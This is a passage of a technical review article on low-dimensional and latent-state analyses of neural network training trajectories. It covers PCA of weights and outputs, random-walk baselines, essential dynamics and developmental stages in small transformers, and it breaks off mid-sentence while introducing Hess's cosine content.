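# Low-dimensional and latent-state models of neural network training trajectories

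## Training as a path through weights, outputs or measurements

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers can study the intermediate versions of the network to learn how it came to do the task, but there is too much data to inspect directly. Even a small language model has millions of weights, and a training run can take more than a hundred thousand steps. Low-dimensional and latent-state models summarize a run in a form a person can inspect, either as a curve in two or three dimensions, a series of moves among a few states, or a simple rule for getting from one version of the network to the next.

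### How a run makes a path

The loss, L(w), measures how badly the network with weights w does on a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one operation. At step t the training program computes the gradient ∇L(wₜ), which points in the direction of steepest rise, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

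wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Training repeatedly applies a map from weights to weights. In practice, each step uses a new batch of examples, so the map varies a little from step to step. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. The next weights therefore depend on the batch and any such averages as well as the current weights.

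A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. A training trajectory is the ordered sequence of checkpoints from one run, or of anything computed from them. It depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* that, because of these choices, no two networks share exactly the same trajectory. Some variation remains even when the choices are fixed. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) restarted a 70-million-parameter language model from its published initial weights on the data of the original run. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity between the new weights and the published ones had fallen from 1 to 0.93. Rounding, which depends on the order of additions, is the likely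 cause. In Li's tests on a larger model, the factor that mattered most was how many small batches each processor summed before the processors pooled their results, which changes little except that order.

That model belongs to Pythia, the suite used in much of the research on language-model trajectories. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers give each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the network computes these mixing weights anew for each input. In Pythia, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token.

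Every Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints: the initial weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) kept this schedule and added nine more seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches, so comparing these runs cannot separate the effects of the two.

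The spacing of checkpoints limits what a trajectory can show. Of the 154 Pythia checkpoints, 143 come from step 1,000 or later, so an average over all of them mostly reflects the later part of training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied a temporary dip in which Pythia models do worse than chance at picking the right name to complete a sentence, but could not date the change precisely because the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. Dahiya and Blondin retrained a model, released as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, with a checkpoint every 50 steps through the transition, and found that performance in that run was lowest at step 2,850. Pythia's earliest checkpoints are closer together, at doubling intervals, which allowed *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) to place a sudden growth of word-category structure inside the models between steps 32 and 64. Abrahao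 could not look for the same onset in OLMo-2, another open model, because it has no public checkpoint between step 0 and step 300. Checkpoint files can also be faulty. Abrahao found that eight revisions of Pythia-2.8B had loaded as identical weights without any warning. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which also found a corrupt copy of that model, recommends comparing a content hash of every checkpoint before any analysis.

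### Three spaces for one run

The most literal training trajectory is the path of the weights themselves. A network with d weights is a point in d-dimensional weight space, and a training run is a sequence of such points. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) uses this representation, where wₜ is the weights at checkpoint t and Δwₜ = wₜ₊₁ − wₜ is the update. Because t counts checkpoints, one update on the paper's Pythia paths covers 1,000 optimizer steps.

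Hoogland and colleagues track behaviour instead. They fix a set of n inputs, run every checkpoint on all of them, and string the results into one long vector:

aₜ = (f(x₁; wₜ), f(x₂; wₜ), …, f(xₙ; wₜ))

A network can be represented by its outputs on n chosen inputs. If it returns m numbers per input, these outputs form a vector with mn coordinates, which is a point in output space, or prediction space when the outputs are class probabilities. The choice of inputs matters because a change in the network moves the point only if it changes the outputs on those inputs.

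A trajectory can also consist of a short list of measurements taken at each checkpoint. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces each checkpoint to 14 metrics, including the average size of the weights in each layer (their L₁ and L₂ norms), the mean and variance of weights and biases, and statistics of each weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs. Raw weights have too many coordinates for the paper's statistical model, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of coordinates. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same 14 metrics to language models.

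These three versions of a run can disagree. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units,

f(x) = a₁ σ(w₁x) + a₂ σ(w₂x),

where σ(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The table compares four settings of its weights.

| Network | (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) | Output at x = 2 and x = −1 | L₂ norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −2, 3, 1) | 6 and 2 | 3.87 |
| Hidden units swapped | (−2, 1, 1, 3) | 6 and 2 | 3.87 |
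| First unit rescaled by 10 | (10, −2, 0.3, 1) | 6 and 2 | 10.25 |
| Signs of a₁ and a₂ reversed | (1, −2, −3, −1) | −6 and −2 | 3.87 |

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, moves the network a distance of about 5.1 in weight space but does not change its outputs, because f is a sum and the order of its terms does not matter. The rescaled network also computes the same function, but its norm is nearly three times as large. Reversing the output signs negates the function without changing the norm.

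*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations that change a network's weights but not its outputs. One is reordering the units in a layer, and a layer of ten units has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent orderings. Reordering is mainly a problem when comparing runs, because two seeds may reach similar functions with their units in different orders, and the distance between their weights then largely reflects the ordering. Rescaling can matter within a single run. Because it is continuous, weight decay, a standard method that pulls all weights towards zero, can move a network along a line of equivalent settings without changing its outputs. Attention layers have an even larger family of such transformations, because one can multiply the matrices that produce their "queries" and "keys" by suitable invertible matrices that cancel in the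 result.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual first tool in any of these spaces. It replaces the original axes with new ones at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the data vary along each. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on biological data, gives the example of a cigar-shaped cloud of points, where the first axis runs along the cigar's length.

Suppose a network returns one number per input, and someone has run four of its checkpoints on three inputs.

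| Step | Input A | Input B | Input C | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −9 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 8 | −3 | −3 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 3 | −3 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

One first centres the table by subtracting each column's average, here 5, 3 and 8, so that the row for step 0 becomes (−5, −1, −8). Without centring, the analysis would mostly measure how far the average output lies from zero, which has nothing to do with how the network changed but accounts for 392 of the 608 units of squared length in the raw table.

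The centred points vary most along the direction (2, 1, 2)/3, the first principal component (PC). Projecting the row for step 0 onto it gives (−5·2 − 1·1 − 8·2)/3 = −9. The second component is (1, 2, −2)/3. The squared coordinates sum to 180 along the first component and 36 along the second, out of a total of 216, so the two components explain 83% and 17% of the variance and leave none for a third. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the share of variance each explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. In real runs, the first few components leave more of the variance unexplained. For a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues report 56%, 15% and 7% for the first three components, which leaves 22% unexplained.

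In this example, the first component is overall progress. The second falls and then recovers, because the output on C rose early while the outputs on A and B rose late. Plotting the two components against each other gives an arch, even though nothing sudden happened. An arch therefore needs no special explanation. Neither does a high explained variance, because a random walk in many dimensions also concentrates its variance in a few components.

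The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a plotted curve and its mirror image carry the same information. After centring, T checkpoints span at most T − 1 dimensions. The 154 checkpoints of a full Pythia run therefore fit exactly into 153 dimensions, whether the model has 70 million weights or 12 billion. This makes "a few components suffice" a weaker claim than it would seem from the number of weights.

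### Coordinates, states and laws of motion

PCA gives each checkpoint a position in continuous coordinates, and nearby checkpoints usually get nearby positions. The analyst looks for bends in the path or places where several runs diverge. PCA doesn't mark where one stage ends and another begins, so the analyst has to choose those boundaries by eye or with a further rule.

Hu and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unseen states and that the states follow one another with fixed probabilities. They chose discrete states because earlier work had found qualitatively distinct phases in learning. But such a model also divides smooth change into segments, so finding several states is only weak evidence that training has several stages.

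A law of motion is a rule for getting from one point of the path to the next. Gradient descent is already such a rule, but it has as many variables as the network has weights. Dynamic mode decomposition, the practical tool of the Koopman approach, instead fits a linear rule to a few combinations of the weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, fit a linear map to five recent updates, run it forward over the next five checkpoints, and compare the predicted direction with the actual one. This kind of test can show that a rule is wrong, whereas PCA returns components for any set of points.

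### Events to compare a path with

A bend in a curve or a change of hidden state may mark a new stage of training. To find out, researchers check whether something else about the network changed at the same time.

One candidate event is the appearance of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a new task by using material in its input, without any change to its weights. Hoogland and colleagues measure it as the loss at an early position in a text minus the loss at a later one. The score is positive when the model predicts better with more preceding text.

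Another is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves on them quickly. When this improvement happens varies a great deal with the random seed. When Hu and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 with 40 seeds, some runs improved on new examples thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others.

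The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a continuous measure rather than an event. It estimates a model's effective complexity from how fast the loss rises around its weights w*. One samples many nearby settings w, with a preference for those of low loss and a penalty for straying far, and computes

LLC ≈ (n / log n) × (average of L(w) − L(w*)),

where n is the number of training examples. If the loss curves upwards like a bowl in every one of d directions, the theoretical value is d/2. Flat directions, such as the rescaling in the four-weight network above, lower it. Hoogland and colleagues read a rising LLC as a model growing more complex and a falling one as a model growing simpler, and they use the plateaus of the curve as boundaries between stages. The estimator formally assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training need not be, so the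 case for using it there rests on how well its plateaus match other changes in the network.

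## Principal components of the weights, and how a random walk imitates them

When PCA is applied to a run's weights, the data matrix may have millions of columns, one per weight, but only a few hundred rows, one per checkpoint. In practice, the program computes the dot product of every pair of centred rows and finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, which is much smaller. These eigenvectors, once scaled, are the coordinates to plot. The distances between checkpoints determine the dot products, so the plot depends only on those distances.

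Early plots of neural network training suggested simpler paths than researchers had expected, as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) recount in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Researchers had thought the loss landscape of a large network might contain poor local minima, plateaus, cliffs and winding canyons. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, and found that it often decreased along the whole line. Lorch proposed projecting the training path onto its principal components in 2016, and two years later Hao Li and colleagues noted that the first two components captured most of the variance. A smooth, nearly flat curve in a space of millions of dimensions looks like evidence that training follows a simple route.

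### The components of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what the same plot looks like for a path that has no route. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step whose average is zero:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between positions s and t is then |t − s|, if the average squared step length is 1. These distances are the same for every such walk, so PCA produces the same picture each time.

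The picture follows from a short calculation. For n positions, the inverse of the table of dot products (leaving aside the constant direction that centring removes) is the operation

(Lf)ₜ = 2fₜ − fₜ₋₁ − fₜ₊₁,

with only one neighbour to subtract at each end. The curves that L rescales without changing their shape are cosines:

fₖ(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

L multiplies the k-th cosine by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)). The squared coordinates along component k therefore add up to the reciprocal of that number, which is close to n²/(π²k²) when n is large. The squared distances of all positions from their average add up to (n² − 1)/6. Dividing one by the other gives the share of variance in component k:

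share of component k ≈ 6/(π²k²)

This comes to 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. The first 12 together account for 95%, and about 60 account for 99%, regardless of the walk's length or number of dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same formula differently. One of their intermediate lines divides by n(n + 1)/2, the total before centring, which would make the shares add up to one third. They then set the constant by requiring the shares to add up to one, so their final result is right.

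The coordinates are as regular as the shares. Over the course of the walk, the kth component follows a cosine whose amplitude falls as 1/k. The first component runs once from one end of its range to the other, which looks like steady progress. The second goes out and back, and the third makes one more turn. Plotting two components against each other therefore gives a Lissajous curve, which for the first two is a parabola because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. In the four-checkpoint example above, the second component took the values 3, −3, −3 and 3, which is exactly the k = 2 cosine. The parabola turns at the midpoint of the walk even though nothing has happened there, so a turning point needs outside evidence before it can count as a milestone.

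Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The simulated coordinates followed the predicted cosines, usually to within the width of the plotted line, and each component's share of the variance matched the formula except at the very last components. Making the steps larger in some directions than in others hardly changed the result. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, moved some variance towards the leading components in walks of finite length.

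PCA can produce oscillating components without randomness in the data. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that they also arise from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from copies of one brief signal shifted in time. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper for neuroscientists, compares the effect to a low-pass filter, since many different signals share the same slow part and so many different datasets yield similar components. It illustrates the problem with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a featureless cloud, separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur. Weights change gradually, so checkpoints close in time are close in weight space, and we should expect smooth components from almost any run.

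### Real training beside the random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the theory with the training of two models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The other was ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, which they trained for 150,000 steps on the much larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the weights every 100 steps throughout training, and at every step in three 1,500-step windows at the beginning, middle and end. ResNet-50 was too large for direct PCA, so they first used a random projection to reduce its weights to 30,000 dimensions.

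In the middle of training, ResNet-50's path looked almost the same as the simulated walk. The main difference was extra variance in the first component, which bent the ends of the parabola slightly outwards. A walk with drift, which adds a small constant step to every random one, has the same feature, because the first component aligns with the drift and the others behave as they do without it. The first component was most dominant at the end of training.

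The linear classifier behaved differently. Early on it moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk, but by mid-training the variance was spread much more evenly over the components after the first. This is how a random walk in a bowl behaves:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Here α is the strength of the pull towards the bottom. A walk that starts at the bottom spreads like a free random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, until its distance from the bottom is about 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the average step length. For α = 0.01, that is about 50 steps and a distance of 7 step lengths. In many dimensions, the walk then wanders around a sphere of that radius and almost never returns to the bottom. If the bowl is steep in some directions and shallow in others, the shallow directions dominate the leading components, because the walk can go further along them. The leading components of a long stretch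 of late training may therefore be directions in which the loss hardly changes.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about plots of a network's activations from one layer to the next, argues that seeing random-walk behaviour means having found no pattern. That is true of the ResNet-50 plot, but the training itself had a pattern, since random steps would not have brought the network to 71% accuracy on images it had not trained on. The variance shares reflected little of this learning. Plots of outputs have the same limitation. Hoogland and colleagues report shares of 56%, 15% and 7% for a small language model, which are close to the random-walk values, so those shares alone are not evidence of organized development.

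### Is grokking one-dimensional?

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) makes the strong claim that the weights' evolution is "essentially one-dimensional". Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, and the models grokked four of them. Xu saved the 128 × 128 attention matrices every 100 steps and later ran PCA on the path of each matrix separately. In the grokking runs, the first component accounted for 68–83% of the variance, though a later passage gives the range as 70–94%.

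The random-walk baseline of 61% applies here because Xu subtracts the initial weights and then centres each column, and the centring cancels the subtraction. A run that groks near step 3,000 leaves about 30 snapshots, for which the exact formula still gives 61%. The first component explains 68–83% of the variance in these runs, 7 to 22 percentage points more than in a random walk.

Xu compared the runs with random walks and found the runs 5 to 20 standard deviations above the walks, though the paper does not describe how the walks were built. Even a small difference can amount to many standard deviations here, because with 30 snapshots and 16,384 equally likely directions, the first component's share varies by only about 0.3 percentage points between random walks. A run at 63% would already stand out. The comparison is good evidence that the weights were not taking a pure random walk, but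 it does little to show how closely they followed a line.

Over 30 snapshots, adding a constant drift one eighth as long as each step of the random walk raises the first component's share of the variance from 61% to 68%, and a drift three tenths as long raises it to about 83%. The updates in different intervals are still nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.015 in the first walk and 0.08 in the second.

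Drift would also explain why Xu found that the first component's share rises as the analysis covers more of the run. In a random walk without drift, the share stays near 61% once the walk is longer than a few snapshots. Distance due to drift grows in proportion to time, while distance due to random steps grows with the square root of time, so drift gradually accounts for more of the movement. A high share is not specific to grokking, since Xu's runs without weight decay also had fairly high shares and almost none of them grokked.

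The baseline depends on how one prepares the data. The table gives the first component's share of the variance for a pure random walk with steps of constant average size, in a space with many more dimensions than checkpoints.

| Checkpoints and centring | Share of first component |
|---|---|
| Many, evenly spaced, centred | 61% |
| Four, evenly spaced, centred | 68% |
| Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, centred | 62% |
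| Eighteen, at steps 1, 2, 4, … 131,072, centred | 70% |
| Many, evenly spaced, measured from the start without centring | 81% |

Without centring, the first component also captures the average distance from the starting point, which grows in any walk. The formula becomes 8/(π²(2k − 1)²), which gives 81%, 9% and 3% for the first three components. If Xu had not centred the data, a result of 68–83% would have been mostly below the random-walk value of 81%, although the runs' own shares would also have changed.

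Uneven checkpoint spacing changes the baseline because PCA counts every checkpoint equally. On a doubling schedule, many checkpoints are close together near the start and the last few are far away, so a single direction captures more of the variance. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are evenly spaced, so its baseline hardly changes.

Shrinking steps have the same effect in reverse, crowding the checkpoints together at the end. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model on artificial data, measured how quickly its steps shrank, and simulated a random walk whose steps shrank at the same rate. The two sets of plots were very similar, and both resembled the paths of the CIFAR-10 classifier and ResNet-50 over the whole of training. A run whose speed changes therefore needs its own baseline, even if its checkpoints are saved at regular intervals.

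Xu also tested whether the leading directions are enough for learning. After step 500, Xu removed a chosen fraction of the gradient outside a 16-dimensional space built from the leading components. Removing all of it prevented generalization in all 12 runs, so movement outside the leading components was necessary. Confining training to 16 random directions also prevented generalization. Removing three quarters delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, while doing the same with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Xu takes this as evidence that the leading directions are special, but the random control is weak. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so removing three quarters of the rest mainly shrinks the whole gradient, and Xu's Adam-type optimizer largely compensates for a change of overall scale.

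### A random walk matched to the path

A fairer baseline copies the irregular steps of the path under study. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, built one for a different kind of optimization, in which the language model's weights stay fixed. They adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced the first word-piece of a text, then the first two, and so on until the method failed. The successful vectors, one for each length, form the path. Across several model families, 30–100 components explained 99% of the path's variance in 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. A random walk with equal steps needs about 60, which is within that range.

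As a control, Tarasov and colleagues shuffled the lengths of a path's jumps and gave each jump a random direction. This keeps the mixture of long and short jumps but removes their order and any preferred direction. They then counted the components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the real and random paths.

| Model | Average points per path | Components, real path | Components, matched walk |
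|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million weights | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

In the three smaller models, the real paths needed 11–18% fewer components than the matched walks. Most of their apparent simplicity comes from adding up steps, as Tarasov and colleagues acknowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the real path needed 61% more components than its control, so it is not unusually low-dimensional, even though its 83 components are a small fraction of 4,096.

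The reason for the reversal is unclear. Model size is only one possible explanation, because the largest model also belongs to a different family and its paths have over four times as many points as those of the next largest. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the path moves between separate regions and picks up new directions on the way. As evidence, they report that its long and short jumps came in runs, with a correlation of 0.44 between the lengths of neighbouring jumps, compared with about zero after shuffling. But a random walk in a bowl also spreads its variance over more components than a free one, so the same excess could arise without organized movement between regions if the vector tends to turn back on itself.

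The number of components depends as much on how many points the path has as on its shape. When Tarasov and colleagues added 128 tokens at a time with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final texts were about as long as before, but the number of components fell from 33 to 2.4, largely because the path now had only two or three points.

### Controls for a claim of low dimension

Researchers who report that a few components explain most of the variance in a training run should say how many checkpoints they analysed, how the checkpoints were spaced and whether the data were centred. They should also run the same analysis on random walks with the same step lengths as the run, and report the difference in percentage points or number of components as well as its statistical significance.

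A walk in random directions is a lenient control, however, because the 61% formula assumes that the steps spread over many more directions than there are checkpoints. If a network's updates favour a small set of directions, even a random walk among them will have a higher share than the formula gives. To allow for this, one can reverse a random half of the real updates and add them all up again, which preserves the length and axis of every update but removes any steady drift. Shuffling the order of the updates tests something different, because the shuffled path still ends where the real one did. If the shuffled path has the same variance shares as the real one, the run may have a consistent direction, but the shares are not evidence of distinct stages.

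A training path can also be low-dimensional even if the good solutions occupy a higher-dimensional region. Tarasov and colleagues started from the same input vector with different learning rates and reached equally good solutions. These solutions lay in largely independent directions, about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from one another as from the starting point.

The components can also be tested on new data by computing them from the first half of a run and measuring how much of the movement in the second half lies in the space they span. A random walk in many dimensions scores close to zero, because its later steps are nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones, even though PCA of the whole walk puts 83% of the variance in three components. A run that stays in a small subspace scores high. Steady drift also scores high, so movement along the drift direction should be reported separately.

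## Essential dynamics of a single run

PCA can also follow what a network computes instead of its weights. In essential dynamics, or trajectory PCA, the analyst applies PCA to a run's path in output space, where each checkpoint is the vector of its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. If F(t) is the vector for checkpoint t, F̄ is the average vector and uₖ is the kth principal component, the coordinates to plot are

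γₖ(t) = uₖ · (F(t) − F̄)

The last step is smoothing. Outputs jitter from one checkpoint to the next, so the analyst replaces the point at each checkpoint t with a weighted average of the points around it, where the point at checkpoint s has a weight proportional to exp(−(s − t)²/2σ²). A larger σ removes more jitter but also flattens brief, real changes.

### From proteins to transformers

The term "essential dynamics" comes from the study of proteins. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins* (1993), Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen applied PCA to atom positions in computer simulations of the enzyme lysozyme. They first removed the drifting and tumbling of the whole molecule, which change every coordinate but not the protein's shape. Most of the remaining motion lay in a few directions, which they called the essential subspace. In the other directions, the atoms only vibrated about fixed averages.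 Neuroscientists use PCA similarly on recordings of many neurons, treating the firing rates at each moment as one point on a path.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They recorded every saved model's loss on each of 10,000 tokens, all from different texts. PCA of these lists of losses gave a path for each training run. The paths of models with more than one layer turned at about the time the models became better at using earlier text.

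In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues adopted the name essential dynamics and applied the method to two small transformers. For their language model, they also used 10,000 tokens, each from a different text and position, but recorded logits instead of losses. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The model outputs a logit for each of the 5,000 tokens in its vocabulary at each position, and the analysis keeps one of them.

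Adding the same amount to all 5,000 logits at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a recorded logit can change even when the prediction doesn't. The losses that Olsson and colleagues used don't have this problem.

The second transformer performs linear regression. Each input sequence contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four random numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights are new in every sequence, so the transformer has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. Hoogland and colleagues ran 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints on 1,024 such sequences and kept the complete output, 80 numbers per sequence or 81,920 per checkpoint.

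Only eight of the 80 numbers are predictions of y. The other 72 don't affect the loss, but PCA includes all 80 and gives more weight to those that vary more, so the components may partly describe outputs that the transformer was never trained to get right.

The plotted curve was smoothed with a σ that ranged from 15 in the earliest stage to 60 partway through the second. If these numbers count checkpoints, as the description suggests, the narrowest setting is 1,500 steps, longer than the 1,000-step first stage. The widest is 6,000 steps, which would shrink an oscillation with a 20,000-step period to about 17% of its amplitude.

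### Why outputs, and which ones

Working with a network's outputs instead of its weights removes irrelevant motion, roughly as removing the tumbling did for lysozyme. Swapping two hidden units or rescaling one of them changes the weights but leaves the outputs unchanged, so it doesn't affect their trajectory. The components are also easier to interpret because each entry corresponds to a particular token in a particular text, rather than to one weight among millions, and a person can read the texts with the largest entries.

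For regression, distance in output space has a direct meaning as well. If f(t) holds only the predictions on n examples and y holds the right answers, then

‖f(t) − y‖² = n × (mean squared error at checkpoint t)

Training therefore brings the path closer to a fixed target, and the loss measures the remaining distance. Distances between logits have no such simple relation to a language model's loss. For the regression transformer, the identity applies only to the one output in ten that the loss uses.

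Essential dynamics cannot detect changes inside the network until they affect its outputs. In the language model, for example, the attention heads that would later work together began to read from and write to a shared set of directions between steps 900 and 6,500. (An attention head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own pattern of attention.) Hoogland and colleagues note that this came before any measurable change in the outputs or attention patterns.

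The choice of inputs matters just as much. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression transformer kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large x, most clearly when the inputs had more than three times the normal variance. In an ordinary batch, fewer than 2% of the x's are as long as the average x at three times the variance, and a whole sequence of them would be extremely rare. A path computed from ordinary sequences would therefore barely show the decline, while one computed from large inputs might have its main turn where the decline occurs.

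The choice of inputs also affects how much each skill contributes to the distance travelled. If a language model learns something that moves 200 of the 10,000 logits by 5 units each, this adds 200 × 25 = 5,000 to the squared distance, half as much as a change of 1 unit in every logit. A skill that few of the chosen tokens require will therefore have little influence on the leading components, however suddenly it appears.

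### The stages of the two runs

The language model has two attention layers and 3.36 million weights, but no feed-forward layers, which most transformers have. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Hoogland and colleagues divide the run into five stages.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one |
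| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, meaning frequent sequences of three or more tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were close to the best possible for a model that sees only the current token. Until then, erasing its information about token positions made almost no difference. Afterwards, erasing it made the predictions worse, as expected if the model had started to use the order of several tokens.

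The third and fourth stages produce two parts of one mechanism. A previous-token head in the first layer gives each position information about the token just before it, and an induction head in the second layer uses that information to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the induction head attends to the position whose previous token was A, which holds B, and raises the predicted probability of B. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model's predictions of the pieces of "Dursley" improved from the name's second appearance onwards. Over the same stage, its loss at the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss at the 50th.

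The regression transformer has 51,717 weights and trained for 500,000 steps.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about 0, the best guess without context |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the task from earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It became worse on large inputs, and many normalization weights went to zero |
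| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

All of these boundaries come from the curve of the local learning coefficient, the estimate of a model's effective complexity, and not from essential dynamics. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed that curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and put a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it. They then looked for supporting evidence by checking whether behaviour, internal structure and the path of the outputs changed at similar times.

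Four of the boundaries are firmer than the rest because the curve switches between rising and falling there, so its slope must pass through zero. These are the language model's boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps and the regression transformer's at 40,000 and 320,000. At the other four, the curve only slows down, so the boundary depends on how small a slope counts as a plateau. A looser threshold gave four more candidate boundaries for the regression transformer, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that a small vocabulary makes the plateau after the bigram stage more prominent, because individual bigrams are more frequent.

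### How much the explained variance shows

The table compares the shares of variance that Hoogland and colleagues report for the two models with the shares for high-dimensional random walks. The random-walk shares are calculated with the same theory as the 61% baseline for weights.

| Path | First | Second | Third | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Random walk, evenly spaced checkpoints | 61% | 15% | 7% | 17% |
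| Random walk, logarithmically spaced from step 1 to 50,000 | 66% | 14% | 6% | 14% |
| Regression transformer | 65% | 8% | 5% | 22% |
| Random walk, evenly spaced, step lengths following the regression transformer's learning rate | 74% | 11% | 5% | 10% |

The language model's shares are too close to a random walk's to be evidence of structure. They are slightly lower, whereas an unusually simple trajectory would have higher ones. Independent jitter could explain the difference. Adding enough jitter to every checkpoint of the evenly spaced walk to make up 8% of the total variance changes the shares to 56%, 14% and 6%.

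The first component explains 65% of the variance in the regression transformer's run, compared with 61% for a random walk with equal steps. But the transformer's learning rate rose steadily for the first half of training and fell for the second. If step lengths follow the learning rate, checkpoints crowd together at both ends of the path, and the first component of a random walk explains about 74%, more than in the real run. The real run also has less variance in its second component than either walk, so it is not simply a random walk. It could be a random walk with a pull back towards some point, or with a lot of jitter, and neither would imply stages.

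The comparison is harder to interpret for the language model because Hoogland and colleagues do not specify the checkpoint spacing they used for essential dynamics. They saved the model every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of their analyses. With even spacing, two thirds of the checkpoints come from the last stage, in which they found no significant change, and fewer than 2% come from the bigram stage, which accounts for half of the fall in loss. With logarithmic spacing, about 63% would come from the bigram stage and about 10% from the last stage. Logarithmic spacing also raises the random-walk baseline from 61% to 66%, which would put the observed 56% further below it.

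Spacing also changes where the components turn. The second component of a random walk of this length turns at step 25,000 with even spacing, but near step 11,000 with logarithmic spacing, in the middle of the stage when the induction heads formed. An analyst could easily mistake that turn in the real run for a sign of the new heads, although a random walk would turn at the same place.

Researchers who simulate proteins ran into this problem earlier. In 2000 the biophysicist Berk Hess showed that the leading components of protein simulations can look like those of random diffusion, and proposed a measure now known as cosine content. For component k of a path of duration T it is

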